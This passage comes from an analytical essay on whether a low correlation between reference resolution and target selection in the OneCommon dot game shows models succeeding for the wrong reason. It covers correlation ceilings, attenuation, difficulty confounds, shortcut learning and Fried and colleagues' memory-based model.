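With a gap of this size, the reference scores of successful and failed dialogues still overlap a lot. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. A randomly chosen successful dialogue would then have a higher reference score than a randomly chosen failed one about 64% of the time, versus 50% if reference scores were unrelated to success. The model would choose correctly in about 78% of the dialogues with above-average reference scores and about 60% of the others.

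Squaring 0.23 gives 0.053, so the reference score accounts for about 5% of the variance in success. Predicting success from the reference score with the best straight line gives a squared error about 5% smaller than predicting 69% for every dialogue. The difference between 60% and 78% describes the same relationship, although it sounds much stronger.

The correlation is small but very unlikely to be zero. With about 520 dialogues in a test set, the standard error of a single run's correlation is about 0.04, and 0.23 is the average of ten runs.

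The same gap in reference scores also produces a smaller correlation when success is very common or very rare. For a model that chose correctly 95% of the time, a gap of half a standard deviation would give a correlation of only 0.11. So if a more accurate model has a lower correlation, its choices may still be just as closely tied to its references.

### The highest value the correlation could reach

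All successful dialogues get the same selection score, but their reference scores differ. This variation would keep the correlation below 1 even if the relationship between the two scores were perfect.

If the reference scores followed a normal curve and fully determined success, the model would choose correctly in the 69% of dialogues with the highest scores and fail in the rest. The successful dialogues would average 0.51 standard deviations above the overall mean and the failed ones 1.14 below it. Multiplying the gap of 1.65 by 0.46 gives a correlation of 0.76.

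The general formula for this ceiling is φ(z)/√(pq), where p and q are the proportions of successes and failures, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that separates them. *Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions* (Barbiero, 2024) reports that the ceiling peaks at 0.80 when half the results are successes. *Maximal Correlation Between Normal and Dichotomous Variables* (Gradstein, 1986) argues that researchers should judge an observed correlation against this ceiling rather than against 1.

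By that standard, 0.23 is about 30% of the maximum. Linacre's conversion table in *Biserial correlation* gives the same result, multiplying the point-biserial coefficient by 1.31 at this success rate to turn 0.23 into 0.30. The converted figure estimates how strongly the reference score would correlate with a graded quantity underlying success, such as how close the model came to choosing the right dot, assuming this quantity also follows a normal curve.

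Barbiero shows that the ceiling on the correlation depends on how the scores are distributed. If the reference scores were spread evenly, the ceiling for a 69% success rate would be 0.80. If the scores formed two tight clusters, one for successes and one for failures, the ceiling could approach 1. A ceiling of 0.76 or more is far above 0.23, so the use of a yes-or-no result explains only a small part of why the correlation is low.

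Test designers use the same coefficient to check whether people who answer a question correctly also do better on the whole test. Wright (1992), in *Point-biserial Correlations and Item Fits*, quotes a textbook that recommends values between 0.30 and 0.70, by which 0.23 would be a little too low. But he objects that this rule excludes very easy and very hard questions and may also reject good ones.

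### A reference score that starts near 80%

The reference score that Udagawa and Aizawa correlated with success is a crude measure of tracking, because a program that always answers "no" gets just under 80%. The number of expressions of each kind in their average test set determines the exact baseline.

| Dots in the referent | Expressions | Dots that need a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.5 | 0 |
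| 1 | 2,782.5 | 2,782.5 |
| 2 | 587.9 | 1,175.8 |
| 3 | 283.3 | 849.9 |
| 4 | 81.0 | 324.0 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 165.0 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 258.0 |
| 7 | 22.3 | 156.1 |
| Total | 3,981.5 | 5,711.3 |

Each expression requires seven yes-or-no judgements, for a total of 27,870.5. The right answer is "yes" for 5,711.3 of them, or 20.5%, so always answering "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The joint model's 85.9% is only 6.4 points higher, less than a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

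The test set has about 519 dialogues, so an average dialogue contains 7.7 expressions and 54 judgements, of which 11 should be "yes". The program that always answers "no" would get 43 of the 54 right, and the joint model gets about 46. A model that followed the conversation perfectly would get all 54 right, which is 11 more than the program that always answers "no".

The baseline also varies between dialogues. Always answering "no" scores 86% on a dialogue with eight expressions that each refer to a single dot, but only 71% if four of the eight refer to three dots each. The per-dialogue scores therefore vary partly because some players talk about groups more than others do, even if the model interprets every player's expressions equally well.

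Subtracting each dialogue's "always no" score would remove this baseline difference. Another option is to correlate success with exact match, which gives almost no credit for always answering "no". But the joint model gets only two or three exact matches in an average dialogue, and one match more or fewer would change the dialogue's score by 13 points. Udagawa and Aizawa don't report either version.

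### Noise in the reference score

Random variation in a score also lowers its correlation with anything else. The share of a score's variance that isn't noise is called its reliability. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) studies this problem for numbers computed from trained models, and defines reliability as the share of the differences between items that would reappear if researchers retrained the model from a new random start. For the reference score, one could also ask how much of the difference between dialogues would reappear if the score used other expressions from the same dialogues.

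The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated 200 people whose true scores on two psychological tasks had a correlation of 0.78. After they added a realistic amount of noise, the correlation fell to 0.33. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.42 each would produce this drop, since 0.78 × 0.42 is 0.33.

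If the question is how tracking relates to the choices the dot model actually made, only the reference score needs correcting. The correction would raise the correlation from 0.23 to 0.26 if that score's reliability were 0.8, to 0.33 if it were 0.5, and to 0.73 if it were 0.1. Udagawa and Aizawa don't report the reliability, so the size of the correction is unknown.

Testing the model on more dialogues would not remove this bias. Rouder and colleagues point out that adding people to a study makes the observed correlation more precise, but only adding trials per person brings it closer to the true correlation. In OneCommon, the dialogues correspond to the people and the referring expressions to the trials, so ten thousand more dialogues with eight expressions each would make the estimate very precise but still too low.

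The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability depends on the number of expressions:

reliability of the average = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here *k* is the number of expressions per dialogue, and *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two expressions from the same dialogue. When *k* is 7.7, a reliability of 0.5 requires a *ρ* of about 0.12. A reliability of 0.1 requires a *ρ* of only 0.014, in which case the model's score on one expression would barely help predict its score on another in the same dialogue.

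Researchers could estimate the reliability by scoring the odd-numbered and even-numbered expressions in each dialogue separately and correlating the two scores. They would need to allow for the baseline first, because a dialogue full of group descriptions may score low in both halves, which would make the score look reliable even if it were a poor measure of tracking.

Spearman's correction can be far off when the estimated reliability is close to zero, because the formula then divides by a tiny number. In another simulation by Rouder and colleagues, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. When Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how hard pictures are for a neural network to classify, it gave correlations above 1 in absolute value for 70 of the 100 picture classes.

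Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by cautious upper estimates of them. In simulations with 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, their method left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time. With 500 items, that fell to 12%, and the method cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A OneCommon test set has about 500 dialogues, so a similar correction might work there.

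The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Li and Ni found an error correlation of 0.28 between two scores from the same training run, and in their simulations an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. Udagawa and Aizawa's two scores also come from the same trained network. Chance features of a training run could make the observed correlation too high if they affect both scores in the same dialogues.

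### If the model either tracked or guessed

A simple calculation shows what the correlation would be if tracking were all or nothing. It isn't in any of the papers. Suppose that in some dialogues the model tracks every referent and always chooses correctly. In the rest it tracks nothing and chooses correctly 32% of the time, which is the accuracy that Udagawa got on successful games from a model that saw only the dots. If *t* is the share of dialogues it tracks, then:

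t + 0.32 × (1 − t) = 0.69

This gives *t* = 0.54. Out of 100 dialogues, the model would track what is being talked about in 54 and guess in the other 46. About 15 of the guesses would be right, making up 21% of the 69 successes.

| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked | 54 | 0 |
| Guessed | 15 | 31 |

Tracking and success are now both yes-or-no variables, and Pearson's coefficient becomes the phi coefficient. It multiplies the two counts where tracking and success agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

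φ = (54 × 31 − 0 × 15) / √(54 × 46 × 69 × 31) = 0.73

The coefficient falls short of 1 because the model succeeds more often (69%) than it tracks what is being talked about (54%). Harshvardhan and Ranjan give a formula for the highest possible phi when two rates differ, and for these rates that maximum is also 0.73.

Even if a fifth of the successes were lucky guesses, the correlation between tracking and success would be 0.73, more than three times the observed value. Noise in the reference score could lower the correlation to 0.23 only if the score's reliability were about 0.1, assuming the noise is unrelated to whether a guess succeeds.

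A reliability that low doesn't fit a model that tracks perfectly in some dialogues and guesses in the others. It would mean that the tracked dialogues score only about 0.6 standard deviations higher on references than the guessed ones, or 5 points if *s* is 8. Perfect tracking should produce a much larger gap.

A 32% success rate without tracking may be too low for a model that has read the dialogue, since even a few words can narrow the choice. The table repeats the calculation with other values for this rate, keeping overall success at 69%.

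| Success rate without tracking | Dialogues tracked | Successes without tracking | Correlation of tracking with success | Reliability needed for 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (a random dot) | 64% | 7% | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 32% | 54% | 21% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 38% | 45% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 23% | 67% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 65% | 11% | 83% | 0.24 | 0.91 |

With the right amount of noise, every row can produce the observed correlation of 0.23, even though the share of successes that came without tracking ranges from 7% to 83%. So the correlation alone isn't enough to tell how often the model succeeded without tracking.

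The exact-match score narrows the range. Assume that the dialogues the model tracked perfectly were about as long as the others. If it had resolved every reference exactly in 54% of dialogues, its exact match would be at least about 54%, but it was only 34%. So the model tracked at most 34 in 100 dialogues perfectly, and at least 35 of the 69 successes, or about half, came in dialogues with at least one wrong referent.

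This standard is strict, because one wrong dot in one of eight expressions is enough to fail it. The counting module raised exact match to 55%, and by the same calculation, as few as 14 of the 69 successes could then include a wrong referent.

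## Does a low correlation show success for the wrong reason?

Udagawa and Aizawa don't spell out how the low correlation supports their conclusion that the dot model was often right for the wrong reason, but the argument needs something like these steps:

1. Solving the end task in the intended way requires tracking the referents.
2. The reference score measures how well the model tracks them.
3. If tracking produced most of the model's successes, the reference score would predict success well.
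4. The reference score predicts success poorly, with a correlation of 0.23.
5. So many of the successes have another source.

The words "in the intended way" matter because if finding the dot required tracking the referents, every success would mean that the model had tracked them, and the conclusion could never be true.

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) sets a similar requirement for models that answer questions about pictures, in which a correct answer implies that the model reasoned correctly and relied on the relevant parts of the picture. Reich and Schultz checked four test sets that researchers commonly use to expose shortcuts. On one of them, GQA-CP-large, an older model called UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers failed a test of whether the model had relied on the relevant objects. A task's definition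 can therefore seem to require a step that its test questions don't. The same is true of OneCommon, where a model that saw only the dots chose correctly in 32% of successful games.

### References that don't affect the choice

A model that tracks only some references gets a lower reference score, even when the ones it misses are irrelevant to the choice. A model with a low score may therefore still have chosen correctly for a good reason.

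A short calculation, which isn't in Udagawa and Aizawa's paper, shows how far this can lower the correlation. Suppose every dialogue has eight referring expressions and only *m* of them affect the choice. Suppose also that the model's scores on the eight expressions vary independently and by the same amount. Then:

correlation of success with the overall score = correlation of success with the relevant score × √(*m*/8)

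The table works backwards from an overall correlation of 0.23.

| Expressions that affect the choice | Correlation of success with the score on those expressions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.65 |

If a single reference determines each choice, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a fairly strong link between resolving that reference and choosing correctly. Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because a model probably resolves most references better in a clearly worded dialogue than in a confusing one.

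Researchers can answer this objection by scoring only the references that matter for finding the dot. The OneCommon corpus records both the referents and the final choice, so a simple version would score only expressions whose referents include the chosen dot. That would leave out some expressions that matter, such as "the triangle" in "the dot to the left of the triangle". A more careful version would hide one expression at a time from human readers and measure how much worse they do at finding the dot. Udagawa and Aizawa report neither analysis, so some of the successes they attribute to the wrong reason may have come from a model that correctly resolved every reference needed to find the dot.

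### What the reference head can miss

Even if every reference mattered, the reference score could be a poor measure of tracking. The selection head never receives the predicted referents, so it may use information that the reference head fails to extract. For example, after each message the network might update an estimate of which dot the players are settling on, without storing which dots "the two smaller ones" refers to. Its choices would then depend on what the players said, but its reference score would be low.

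Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face the same problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a network's input from the numbers that one of the network's layers produces. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the property, but the network may not use it. The layer may also contain the information when the probe fails, in a form that this classifier can't extract.

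Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found a possible case of information that a model holds but doesn't use. They trained probes to predict, from a language model's internal state, how long a reference model would reason about a mathematics problem. The predictions had a rank correlation of almost 0.8 with the actual lengths. They then pushed the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that the probe used. The probe's readings in later layers changed, but the length of the model's reasoning did not. They tried only one layer, one direction and one strength, so a different push might have had an effect.

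The dot model's reference head has an advantage over an ordinary probe because its training also shaped the parts of the network that both heads share. It still missed some of what the network had learned, as the gain from the counting module showed. Even with that module, 45% of the referents were wrong, and it is unclear whether a better readout would recover them. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by changing the model so that its choice has to depend on its predicted referents.

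The answer key can also be wrong. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), language models judged solutions to mathematics problems step by step, and three of them rejected 76% to 85% of the valid solutions that took an unusual form. This is less of a worry for OneCommon, where people made the key, but it would matter if someone repeated the check with a language model as the annotator.

### Tracking without a strong correlation

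Even if every reference matters and the reference score measures tracking perfectly, a model whose successes all come from tracking can still have a low correlation.

One possible cause is too little variation. If a model resolved exactly nine out of ten references in every dialogue, its reference score would never change and could not predict anything. A sample with some variation, but less than usual, lowers the correlation according to a standard formula:

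*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation over the full range of dialogues, and *u* is the spread of reference scores in the sample divided by their spread over the full range. If *r* is 0.50 and *u* is 0.50, the observed correlation is 0.28.

The OneCommon annotation may have had this effect, because it covers only the games the players won. The other 1,569 games probably contained more confusing descriptions, which would have produced a wider range of reference scores.

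The correlation also falls when a model tracks the referents but then chooses badly, perhaps because its selection head is poorly trained. Imagine a model with these results in 100 dialogues:

| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked | 69 | 29 |
| Not tracked | 0 | 2 |

The correlation between tracking and success is only 0.21, although the model tracked the referents in every dialogue where it succeeded. Only dialogues where the model succeeded without tracking count as success for the wrong reason, but the correlation also depends on how often the model tracked the referents and failed.

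The dot model's exact match was far too low for it to have tracked every referent in 98 of 100 dialogues, as the imaginary model did. This is better evidence that many of its successes came without full tracking than the 0.23 correlation is. Whether those successes came for the wrong reason depends on how often the missed referents mattered to the choice.

### Easy dialogues raise both scores

A high correlation would not have proved that the model used the referents either. Some dialogues are easier than others, and a model can do better on these at both resolving references and choosing a dot, even if it does the two separately.

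In the invented example below, the model resolves the references correctly in 80% of easy dialogues and 30% of hard ones. It chooses the right dot in 90% of easy dialogues and 50% of hard ones.

| | Both right | Only choice right | Only references right | Both wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy dialogues | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 hard dialogues | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
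| All 200 | 87 | 53 | 23 | 37 | 0.22 |

The model chooses correctly in 90% of the easy dialogues and 50% of the hard ones, whether or not it has resolved the references correctly. But when we combine the two groups, it chooses correctly in 79% of the dialogues with correct references and 59% of the others. The overall success rate of 70% and the correlation of 0.22 are both close to the dot model's. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain all of Udagawa and Aizawa's correlation, and the model's choices might not depend on its references at all.

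To rule this out, researchers can compare dialogues of similar difficulty. They can measure difficulty by the number of dots the players share and the level of agreement among annotators, since neither depends on the model. They should not measure it by how often the model resolves the references, because that would remove the differences they want to study.

### From the wrong reason to an unreliable model

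Even if a model does use a shortcut, it isn't necessarily unreliable. A shortcut works for as long as the regularity behind it holds.

Two models could each choose correctly in 69 of 100 ordinary OneCommon games. Model A tracks the referents and fails when it misreads one that matters. Model B uses the last message to narrow the choice to two dots, then picks the darker one, which is right in 69 of the games. If researchers then asked new players to agree on faint dots, the darker candidate might be right in only 20 of 100 games. If the new descriptions were as clear as the old ones, Model A would still get about 69 right and Model B would get 20, a difference that would not show in their scores on the ordinary games.

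Researchers could run a version of this test without recruiting anyone. GQA-CP-large redistributes existing questions so that answers common in the training set are less common in the test set. Researchers could similarly split OneCommon by putting most games that ended with a conspicuous dot into the training set and most of the others into the test set.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed how large such a drop can be. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. In MNLI, a widely used training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it.

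McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. In half of the pairs, the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains all the words of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't imply it. The language model BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the new pairs, it scored at least 95% where the rules gave the right answer but only 4% to 16% where they gave the wrong one, while random guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers also found the new pairs harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%).

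BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. An earlier study had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, yet it failed on every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places. McCoy and colleagues think the training examples did too little to make it use this information. When they added 30,000 examples like the new pairs to its training, its accuracy on the new pairs rose to nearly 100%, while its score on the ordinary test, MNLI, barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

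The retrained model could also pick up new shortcuts. In one experiment, the added training examples included passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence, but none that did. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong, perhaps because it had learned to answer "no" to any passive sentence.

A shortcut that holds in every intended use may be harmless. People who need to coordinate will probably keep preferring conspicuous dots, so a model that relies on this habit could do well with new players on new boards. The results from GQA-CP-large also show that many shortcuts survive a change in the data. But to know which changes are safe, the people who deploy a model need to know what the shortcut is, and they can't learn that from a good average score or from a low correlation between a subtask and the end task.

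### Evidence from changed data

If success for the wrong reason makes a model unreliable, correct steps should matter more when the data change. The test that Reich and Schultz applied to picture questions lets us check this for each question individually. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, designed the test to work without a separate readout. The model answers each question three times: with all the objects in the picture, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. It counts as relying on the relevant objects if its answer stays the same without the irrelevant objects and changes without the relevant ones.

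Reich and Schultz report how often each combination of reliance and correctness occurred, so we can calculate how accurate the models were when they did and did not rely on the relevant objects. "Changed" questions come from test sets in which the common answers differ from those in training, or in which rare answers are over-represented.

| Test and model | With reliance, ordinary (%) | With reliance, changed (%) | Without reliance, ordinary (%) | Without reliance, changed (%) |
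|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large, UpDn | 77 | 64 | 61 | 39 |
| GQA-CP-large, LXMERT | 84 | 73 | 66 | 47 |
| GQA-OOD, UpDn | 76 | 59 | 58 | 38 |
| GQA-OOD, LXMERT | 80 | 64 | 60 | 41 |

Accuracy fell in every row, but it fell further when the model did not rely on the relevant objects. On GQA-CP-large, UpDn lost 13 points when it relied on them and 22 when it did not. The gap on GQA-OOD is only about 3 points. For UpDn on GQA-CP-large, reliance and correctness correlate at 0.14 on ordinary questions and 0.21 on changed ones, so a correlation about as low as the dot model's can accompany a substantial difference in accuracy.

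The pattern didn't appear on VQA-HAT-CP, a smaller set, where UpDn was slightly less accurate when it relied on the relevant objects, on both ordinary and changed questions. The ordinary and changed sets also contain different questions, so the table doesn't show what happens to a particular correct answer when its question changes.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step inside the model. In one of their tasks, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. To do this, it has to identify whether the missing name came first or second. The researchers found where Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents this position. For each new sentence, they copied that part of the internal state into the model's processing of a sentence it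 had already completed correctly. If the output changed as it should, they predicted that the model would also complete the new sentence correctly.

They measured these predictions by how often a correct answer received a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary sentences, their method reached 0.999, against 0.822 for a probe that read the model's state at the last word of the prompt. When the language changed, their method reached 0.997, while the probe fell to 0.607. Across five tasks with two kinds of change each, their method gave the best predictions in eight of the ten tests. A step that the model actually uses is therefore a better guide to changed data than information that merely accompanies correct answers. However, the method examines the model while it processes the changed input, so these results don't show that a check on ordinary data would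 have predicted the failures in advance.

A closer link between steps and answers can also make a model more fragile. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small language model to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation. It was right 97% of the time and almost never reached a correct answer through incorrect steps. Another version, which listed only the operations, was right 59% of the time, barely more than a version that gave the answer without any steps (56%), and 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps.

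Nadgir and colleagues then made the equations longer. The version that wrote out every equation kept most of its accuracy up to the longest problems in its training data, while the other declined quickly. The ranking reversed when they inserted random operations into the models' working. With a 30% chance of an insertion at each operation, the version that wrote out every equation gave 190 correct answers and the other gave 428. The insertions did not change the equation's solution, but a model that follows its steps has to undo them and carries any mistake forward, while a model that mostly ignores its steps can ignore the insertions too. Whether a close link between steps and answers makes a model more reliable therefore depends on how the test changes.

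*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict a model's success on individual problems. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved and use the model's internal workings to predict whether it will still succeed when the problem is rewritten. The organisers' two initial methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

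Ishraq and colleagues entered the competition and found that the labels depended mostly on the problem. The organisers had labelled two of the four small models on the same problem in 20 cases, and the two labels matched every time. Their difficulty probe, which treats easier problems as more robust, was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 18 for a method that gave each model the same label on every problem. But on a second set of problems, easier problems were less robust. They trace most of this reversal to the kinds of rewriting involved. In the competition set, the decisive change was often an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, while in the second set it was usually something else. The samples are small, but they show that an apparent link between correct reasoning and robustness could come from difficulty, and that the link may not carry over to another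 set of problems.

Accuracy on unchanged tasks can also mislead. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific work. GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on the original tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%. When the tasks contained an invalid premise, GPT-5.6 lost 31 points and GPT-5.5 lost 21.

### What a report of the check should contain

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose standards for evidence about how a model reaches its answers. They consider final accuracy alone the weakest evidence. Publishing untested steps is slightly better, and checking whether the steps are correct is better still. They recommend measuring both the average share of steps that are correct and the share of solutions in which every step is correct. A dialogue with seven of eight references right would score 88% on the first measure and zero on the second. Where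 possible, they also want researchers to alter a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes as expected.

Neither of these step scores allows for references that don't affect the choice. A relevance-weighted score would do so:

weighted score = (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *x* is 1 if the model resolves an expression correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how much human accuracy falls when readers can't see that expression. Suppose a dialogue has eight expressions, one with a weight of 0.4, one with a weight of 0.1, and six with a weight of zero. A model that resolves only the expression weighted 0.4 gets an ordinary score of 12.5% but a weighted score of 80%. Researchers should fix the weights before seeing the model's results, so that they can't choose weights that favour a particular conclusion.

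A human baseline would show what correlation to expect from someone who does follow the conversation. The same people would have to mark the referents and choose the final dot, so that each dialogue has both scores. The human figures for OneCommon come from separate exercises, so they can't be paired. If careful readers also produced a correlation of about 0.2, the dot model's 0.23 would not suggest that it succeeds for the wrong reason. There is some precedent, since intermediate scores in other dialogue games have failed to predict whether people succeed.

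The report should also give the correlation within each level of difficulty and count how often the model gets both the reference and the choice right, only the reference, only the choice, or neither. These counts show whether a low correlation comes from the model choosing correctly without tracking what is being talked about, or from tracking it and still choosing wrongly.

Every correlation needs a margin of error that covers both the choice of dialogues and the training of the model. Udagawa and Aizawa give the average correlation over ten runs but not how much it varied between them. The existing human score for target selection comes from 76 dialogues with only seven wrong choices, and a human baseline would need far more dialogues. With 76, a correlation of 0.23 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.43. About 350 dialogues would narrow it to roughly 0.1 on either side.

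## What changes when a model is built to use the referents

Some dialogues are easier than others, and this alone can make a model's reference score and its success rise and fall together. To avoid this problem, researchers can intervene by changing one part of the model, keeping the dialogues the same, and measuring whether its final choices improve. They can change how well the model resolves references, or whether the part that makes the choice receives the referents it identifies. If choices depend on references, better resolution should help when that part receives the referents and do little when it doesn't.

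Adding reference training to Udagawa and Aizawa's 2020 model improved its target selection by only one or two points, but the part of the model that chose the target never received the predicted referents. A year later, Fried and colleagues published a model that resolved references differently and passed the predicted referents to the part that chose the target.

### A resolver and a memory

On each turn, a detector in Fried and colleagues' model finds the referring expressions in the partner's message, and a resolver predicts which dots in the model's own window each expression refers to. The model records these dots in a memory and can confirm what the partner described if it found at least one dot for every expression. It then picks the dots to mention next and writes a message about them. At the end of the game, a choice module selects a dot.

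The 2020 model decided on each dot separately, but this resolver scores whole sets. Seven dots can form 128 sets, from the empty set to all seven. If a message contains several expressions, the resolver looks for the sets *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on with the highest total score:

total score = sum of [*f*(*r*ₖ) + *ψ*(*r*ₖ)] over all expressions + sum of *ω*(*r*ₖ, *r*ₖ₊₁) over neighbouring expressions

The term *f* adds up how well each dot in the set fits the words. The term *ψ* scores the set as a group, using the number of dots and how they differ in position, size and shade. For "three gray dots", it can favour sets with exactly three members. The term *ω* compares the sets for neighbouring expressions. In "the black dot to the left of the triangle", it can favour a black dot that lies to the left of the three dots chosen for the triangle.

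The memory holds 64 numbers for each dot. After every message, a small recurrent network updates a dot's numbers based on whether the resolver included that dot in the message's referents. Neither the words nor the dots' appearance enters the memory directly. The choice module combines the memory with the hidden state from the end of the dialogue. Fried and colleagues note that without the memory, this module is equivalent to the target-selection head of the 2020 model. The predicted referents can therefore affect the final choice only through the memory.

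### Better references without better choices

Fried and colleagues removed the memory, then also the structured scoring (*ψ* and *ω*), to find out what each part contributed. They trained ten copies of each version. The table starts from the simplest version and adds the parts back. "Next mentions" is how often the model exactly predicted which dots a human player would mention next.

| Version | Target selection (%) | Exact match (%) | Next mentions (%) | Self-play, 4 shared (%) |
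|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2020 model | 69.3 | 35.0 | – | 50.7 |
| No structure, no memory | 71.6 | 44.3 | 4.8 | 42.3 |
| Structure | 70.9 | 76.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| Structure and memory | 83.3 | 78.2 | 31.1 | 58.5 |
| Structure, memory and partner check | – | – | – | 62.4 |
| People | 90.8 | 86.9 | – | 65.8 |

Adding structure raised exact match by 32 points, to well above the 54.9% that Udagawa and colleagues reached with their counting module. Target selection didn't improve, going from 71.6% to 70.9%, a change smaller than the standard deviation across runs. Neither version passed its referents to the choice module, so the choice couldn't use the better references, and we can't conclude from this result that references don't matter to it.

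Adding the memory had the opposite effect, raising exact match by only 2 points but target selection by 12.4 points, to 83.3%. This closes about 60% of the gap to people. Since the memory receives only predicted referents, the gain almost certainly comes from information about which dots the players had mentioned and when.

This is much better evidence than a correlation that a model can use its references to choose. But Fried and colleagues removed the parts one after the other, so they tested only three of the four combinations:

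| | Choice module gets no referents | Choice module gets referents |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver without structure | 71.6% | not tested |
| Resolver with structure | 70.9% | 83.3% |

The experiment shows that access to the referents matters, but not how accurate they have to be. If a memory filled by the weaker resolver also gave about 83%, a rough record of the mentioned dots would be enough, but if it gave about 72%, the choice would need accurate references.

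Researchers could run two further tests without retraining the model. They could fill its memory with the annotators' referents, and any improvement in accuracy would show how many wrong choices come from wrong references. They could also fill it with the wrong dots, which should lower accuracy sharply if the choice relies on the memory. Fried and colleagues report neither test.

The choice module could also be using the referents in a simple way, such as picking the dot the players mentioned last. That rule depends on what the players said, but it would fail if the last message were "not the black one".

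Even the full model probably gets at least one referent wrong in most dialogues. With 78.2% exact match and 7.7 expressions per dialogue, it would get every referent right in only about 15% of dialogues if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult dialogues, so the true figure should be higher, but it almost certainly isn't close to the 83% of dialogues in which the model chooses correctly. By the same calculation, two human annotators would agree on every referent in only about a third of dialogues. A wrong referent somewhere in a dialogue is therefore weak evidence that the model made the right choice for the wrong reason.

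### Playing the game

In self-play with four shared dots, adding structure raised success from 42.3% to 52.6%, even though it had not improved target selection. The gain can't be credited to better reference resolution alone, because Fried and colleagues used the same structured scoring in the module that picks which dots to mention. Removing it therefore damaged both resolving references and choosing what to mention. Without structure, that module predicted the next mentions correctly only 4.8% of the time.

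This confound matters little for target selection, where people wrote all the messages, but it matters more in self-play, where a model has to start and steer the conversation. The rebuilt 2020 model, which doesn't pick dots to mention before writing, won 50.7% of its games with an exact match of only 35.0%. The version without structure or memory resolved references better but won less often, perhaps because it chose poorly what to mention.

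The last addition, the partner check, uses the resolver to test the model's own messages. The model considers up to 20 candidate sets of dots to mention and writes up to 100 messages for each. It scores each combination of referents *r* and message *u* as follows:

*L*(*r*, *u*) = P(mention *r*)^*a* × P(write *u* given *r*)^*b* × P(resolve *u* as *r*)^*c*

Fried and colleagues set *a* to 0, *b* to 0.001 and *c* to 0.999, so the score depends almost entirely on how likely the resolver is to recover the intended dots. If that probability is 0.9, even a message the model would write only once in 100 million tries scores 0.88. The model stops searching once the best message for a set scores at least 0.8.

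The check raised the success rate in self-play from 58.5% to 62.4%. With six shared dots, the model succeeded 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.0% for people. Self-play favours this method because the partner has the same resolver, but the check is still only an approximation because the partner sees a different window.

A human partner may understand the same message differently. Fried and colleagues randomly paired crowd workers with either their best system, the 2020 model, or another worker on 100 boards with four shared dots, and collected 718 complete dialogues. With human partners, their system succeeded 50% more often than the 2020 model. Both systems did worse with people than in self-play.

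In one failed game, the person described a medium-sized light grey dot near the middle, and the model replied, "yes, let's pick the larger one". The person had mentioned only one dot, so it was unclear what the dot was larger than.

Overall, the new system did about as well with people as people did with each other. But these workers had not received the individual coaching given to players in the original corpus, such as advice to ask more clarification questions. The workers who did best with other people were substantially less successful with the model. The trial also compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the resolver, the memory or the partner check. Fried and colleagues give no reference scores for these games.

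### Later systems

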